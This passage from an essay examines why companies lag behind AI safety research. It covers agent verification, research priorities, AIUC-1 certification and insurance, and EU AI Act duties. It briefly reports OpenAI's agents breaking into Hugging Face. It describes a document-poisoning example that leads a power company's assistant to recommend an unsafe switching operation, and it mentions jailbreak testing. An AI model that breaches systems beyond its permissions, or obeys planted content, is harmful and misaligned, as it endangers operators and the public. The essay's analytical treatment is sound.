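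The evidence is also mostly self-reported. A responsible AI manager who wants a larger team has a reason to stress the lack of support, and people who agree to such interviews probably care about the subject more than their colleagues do. Although 120 of the 161 papers report the problem, this doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies have it, since researchers often ask directly about challenges. Most of the studies concern predictive models, so their findings may not apply well to work with generative AI. Five of the review's nine authors work for Microsoft, which supplies AI to many of the companies in question.

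Even a company with training, time and good tools would still have to decide what counts as a problem. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) argues that it is misleading to treat every difference between principles and practice as a failure to implement the principles. Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems to combat human trafficking, where nearly everyone has a strong ethical commitment. The participants still disagreed about what responsible action required, partly because police, compliance staff and survivors' groups see different harms.

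Some of these disagreements look like technical choices. Developers may treat certain phrases in online escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but the same phrases appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, so choosing that signal also means deciding whom the system will put under suspicion. A retailer makes a similar choice when it decides which purchases suggest fraud. This suggests that a written principle and a checklist won't settle what a company should do, though the deadlines and missing expertise that other studies describe are still problems.

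### When experiments outrun production

Some companies have built a more capable system than they are willing to use. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies about AI in software development. They placed each company on a scale from 0, where employees use AI tools on their own initiative, to 5, where agents monitor and repair software by themselves. Seven companies were at level 1, with assistants that help employees write and explain code. Four were at level 2, with agents that do limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one was at level 3, with several agents that divide up a task.

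In four of the 12, experiments had gone further than everyday use:

- One company used an agent to search scattered product information, but avoided AI-generated code for embedded devices because engineers found it hard to review and debug.
- Another had evaluated agents for code review without adding them to its workflow.
- A company under safety regulation had built a group of agents that broke down possible malfunctions, rated their severity and produced a table of requirements. It couldn't rely on them for safety work without documented limits on their behaviour.
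- The fourth had agents reviewing code in its own programming languages, and reported that bugs took hours to resolve instead of days or weeks. It still didn't let agents manage the whole process.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues attribute this to a "verification gap" with two parts. Agents often lack information that employees have, because it is spread across departments, written in the company's own terms or too confidential to send to an outside model. The companies also have no automatic way to check whether an agent's work is acceptable. Tests can show that a program runs and returns the expected values, but not that it does everything the company intended. A person has to judge that, which takes more work as agents produce more code.

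Even with better access to information, someone would still have to check the result, and even a better checker would need a written requirement to check against. The safety-regulated company tried a search system that linked its requirements, regulations and code. The system answered complex questions better than an ordinary search, but staff had to redefine the limits of its knowledge for each new context.

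These companies wanted a dependable way to verify an agent's work, and researchers did not yet have one. Some of what looks like slow adoption is therefore a shortage of suitable research. The study is small, however, and the researchers found participants through professional networks, which favoured people who knew a lot about AI. A single employee spoke for each of four large companies. Coding agents are also easier to check than most, so the shortage may be worse for departments that use agents to write contracts or plan staffing.

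### What researchers choose to study

Strauss and colleagues examined whether research concentrates on the problems that appear when people use AI systems. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five AI companies and six American universities. They identified 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities, and used a language model to sort each into one of eight categories.

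Company research was concentrated in two areas, alignment and testing, which mostly concern a model before its release. The researchers used two other language models to assess the testing papers, and only about 15% to 35% appeared to deal substantively with systems already in use. Only four papers in the collection addressed moderation and filtering in practice, although these are among the few protections that customers of a closed model can install themselves.

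A separate keyword search covered subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, false statements and copyright. These accounted for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. Only nine company papers concerned finance, when each institution is credited in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. The percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, including those on subjects such as making models faster, so they don't show how much of the companies' safety research addressed practical risks.

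The division between work before and after deployment is also less certain than it looks. The language model read only titles and abstracts, and could give each paper only one label. The alignment category has "Pre-Deployment" in its name, so every paper in it counts as work before release. It includes some papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with its users, even though Strauss and colleagues regard sycophancy as a risk in use. Both models that examined the testing papers left many unclassified, and one classed most of these as pre-deployment only "when pushed". The paper also gives three different names for the model that did the main sorting.

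None of this reverses the broad finding, because better labels probably wouldn't turn four papers on filtering into a large literature. But the data end in March 2025, before most of the agent research described here, so the balance may have changed.

Research on the security of deployed AI can still assume conditions that a company can't provide. In *SoK*, a review of AI risks to critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) contrast researchers' usual assumptions with the conditions that operators such as power companies face. Researchers often test a system offline, with full access to the model and an attacker of known abilities. A power company has to keep the grid running, connect the model to old equipment and rely on a vendor that keeps the model's internals secret. If a defence takes an hour to investigate an alert, it may perform well in a study but be useless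 to a control room that has five minutes to act.

### Customers' contracts

Managers may pay for safety work when a customer asks for it, even if they wouldn't do so on principle alone. Deng and colleagues describe several studies in which teams gained support this way. In one, by Gutierrez Lopez and Halford (2025), explainability work gained momentum once customers' demand for it became visible.

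A contract can turn that demand into an obligation. A hospital buying a scheduling agent could require the vendor to run the hospital's own test cases, share the results, report incidents and give notice before changing the underlying model. One company in the 12-company study needed old model versions to stay available so that it could reproduce earlier results, so its contracts with outside vendors needed to cover this.

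How demanding such terms are depends on the buyer, who can ask for test results or only for a questionnaire in which the vendor says it tests its product. A small firm probably has little chance of changing a large supplier's standard terms. Negotiating with each customer separately also takes time, which is one reason vendors look for a certificate that many customers will accept.

### Certificates for management and for agents

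ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and reviews. Accredited bodies can certify a company against it. The security executive Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate covers this management system rather than an agent's behaviour. An auditor might confirm that a company has a procedure for approving new agents and follows it, but would not establish how often those agents give customers wrong answers.

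A newer standard, AIUC-1, covers the agents themselves. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that announced $15 million in initial funding in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The company's founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of the evaluation group METR. Their backgrounds make the standard one of the more direct links between people in safety research and ordinary corporate purchasing.

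The tests put an agent through about 5,000 difficult situations, including jailbreaks, attempts to extract confidential data and questions that may lead it to invent facts. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* reports that AI helps run and analyse the tests, while people make the final check. AIUC does the technical testing and issues the certificate. Schellman (2026), the first auditing firm AIUC authorised, gathers other evidence and writes a report. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

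Vendors use these certificates together. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, announced in May that it had earned AIUC-1 certification, in addition to its ISO 42001 certificate and SOC 2 report (an audit of a service company's general controls). It presented the new certificate as assurance that its agents meet the standards of customers' security, legal and procurement teams.

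Zeltser advises buyers to check what a certificate covers. The standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor chooses which product to submit and with which tools. If a vendor certified an agent that could only answer questions, buyers would learn little about a version that could also issue refunds. A vendor can also meet some controls on safety and social effects with documents alone.

He is most concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that depends on them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies similarly took fees from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that the company has a reason to be strict because claims on certified agents would cost it money. That is a fair argument, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC itself bears, and the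 company says "leading insurers" offer the cover.

Outside bodies have since given the standard some authority. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) said that companies in its public registry could display AIUC-1 certification there. In October the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering a certification for AI systems and agents, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The partnership could reduce the concern that AIUC approves its own auditors, if the AICPA gains real control over how those auditors work.

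### Insurance and exclusions

In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, became the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), the policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. For example, it could pay if an agent gave a caller wrong information that caused a loss.

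Insurance compensates people after a loss. It prevents losses only if the insurer's terms change what companies do, perhaps by offering a lower premium for AI agents that need approval before making a payment. Insurers could price fire and theft without perfect science because they had records of past claims. For AI agents, they have mainly simulated tests, and AIUC's announcement includes no figures on actual losses.

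A company without separate AI cover may assume that its ordinary policy will pay for AI-related losses. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, warns that insurers didn't design conventional policies for AI agents and that disputes may already be forming. An insurer can remove the doubt by adding an exclusion, a clause that lists losses it won't pay for. A company whose policy excluded AI would have to bear the loss itself or buy separate cover, and the new insurer might ask for tests. It is unclear how common these exclusions are. A policy that doesn't mention AI gives a company little reason to act, because its managers may not discover the gap until they make a claim.

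### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places direct duties on organizations that deploy high-risk AI systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and generally keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell employees before using such a system at work. Public bodies and some private companies, including lenders that use AI for credit scoring, must assess the system's likely effects on fundamental rights.

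Companies have longer to prepare than the original law allowed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act requires the provider to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market. The deployer mainly has to supervise the system and keep records. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system must monitor how it performs, but doesn't have to run its own test cases before using it. A bank that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

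The law influenced companies well before these dates. Deng and colleagues found that managers often approved spending on responsible AI because they expected regulation. Practitioners in one study worked with people who had helped to draft the Act, so that their toolkits would match it. A postponement could weaken this effect, since a manager with a tight budget can now delay the work longer.

### Tests, documents and evidence of harm

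These pressures differ in whether anyone outside the company examines the system itself:

| Source of pressure | What a company must provide | Outside test of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's contract | Whatever the two sides agree | Only if the customer asks for one |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A documented system for managing AI | No |
| AIUC-1 | An agent for testing, and documents | Yes, though documents alone can meet some controls |
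| Insurance based on AIUC-1 | The certificate | Yes, through the certificate |
| EU AI Act, for deployers of high-risk systems | Oversight, monitoring, logs and notices | No general requirement |

No public study appears to show that any of these certificates reduces harm. Test results can't prove it, because an agent may pass 5,000 simulations and still fail in a situation that nobody simulated. Certified companies might also have fewer incidents only because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. Insurers may eventually have the best data, since they will know which certified agents led to claims, but they don't have to publish it.

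Documents without tests can make a company look careful without changing what it does. Deng and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws. Employers set up procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good faith, whether or not the treatment of employees had changed. An AI committee that meets every month but never stops a project could serve the same purpose. Records are still useful when someone acts on them. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, for example, the company needs the logs to find out why.

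### Whether the gap is a failure

Not all safety research should be judged by how many businesses adopt it. Much alignment research concerns future systems that might deceive their developers or resist correction. A furniture retailer has no use for a paper on this, and such papers aren't written for retailers. If the work succeeds, laboratories will train safer models, and the retailer will benefit without knowing about the research.

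Strauss and colleagues trace the emphasis on alignment partly to a philosophy that puts speculative catastrophes ahead of present harms. But some of these concerns look less remote than they did when the paper appeared in 2025, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face. Research on whether a model will stay within its limits is now useful to any company whose systems such an agent might reach.

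Relying on suppliers can also be efficient. Microsoft closed the EchoLeak flaw for every customer with a single repair. A small business that buys a well-known assistant and gives it narrow permissions may not need to follow safety research itself.

But a supplier can't test everything its customers build. ElevenLabs' platform runs more than three million voice agents for businesses. Even if each of the 5,000 simulations in its certification had tested a different customer's agent, they would have covered only one agent in 600. Each business chooses its own instructions, data and connections to other systems, so technology that is safe for booking haircuts may not be safe for discussing medication.

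Suppliers also lack information about how customers use their models. Strauss and colleagues note that a model reached through a programming interface may come without many of the guardrails in the supplier's own app, and that OpenAI's guidance makes developers responsible for safety when they use the interface. They found little or no published research on how widely or how well developers add their own guardrails. Anthropic's Clio, a privacy-preserving tool for studying how people use its model, covered users of the company's app but not its business customers.

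The customer has the opposite problem, because it knows its own data and staff but can't see how the supplier trained the model. Cobbe and colleagues (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for this limit on what each company can see. In an example from Thapa and colleagues, an attacker alters a document that a power company's AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching operation. Even if the vendor tested the assistant thoroughly, it might never see that document, and the power company could check its documents without knowing how the assistant would use them.

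Companies can reasonably leave research on future models to the laboratories, but they can't assume that a supplier's tests cover their own tools, data and permissions. The clearest failure is the shortage of research on how a supplier's model behaves when combined with these, which neither the supplier nor the company can easily do alone. Companies hold logs that would show where their systems fail, but publishing them could help a competitor or a plaintiff. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give approved researchers access to such records, with legal protection for both the companies and the researchers. American banks already have a similar arrangement. They must report suspicious transactions to the government, and the law shields them from civil liability when they do so in good faith.
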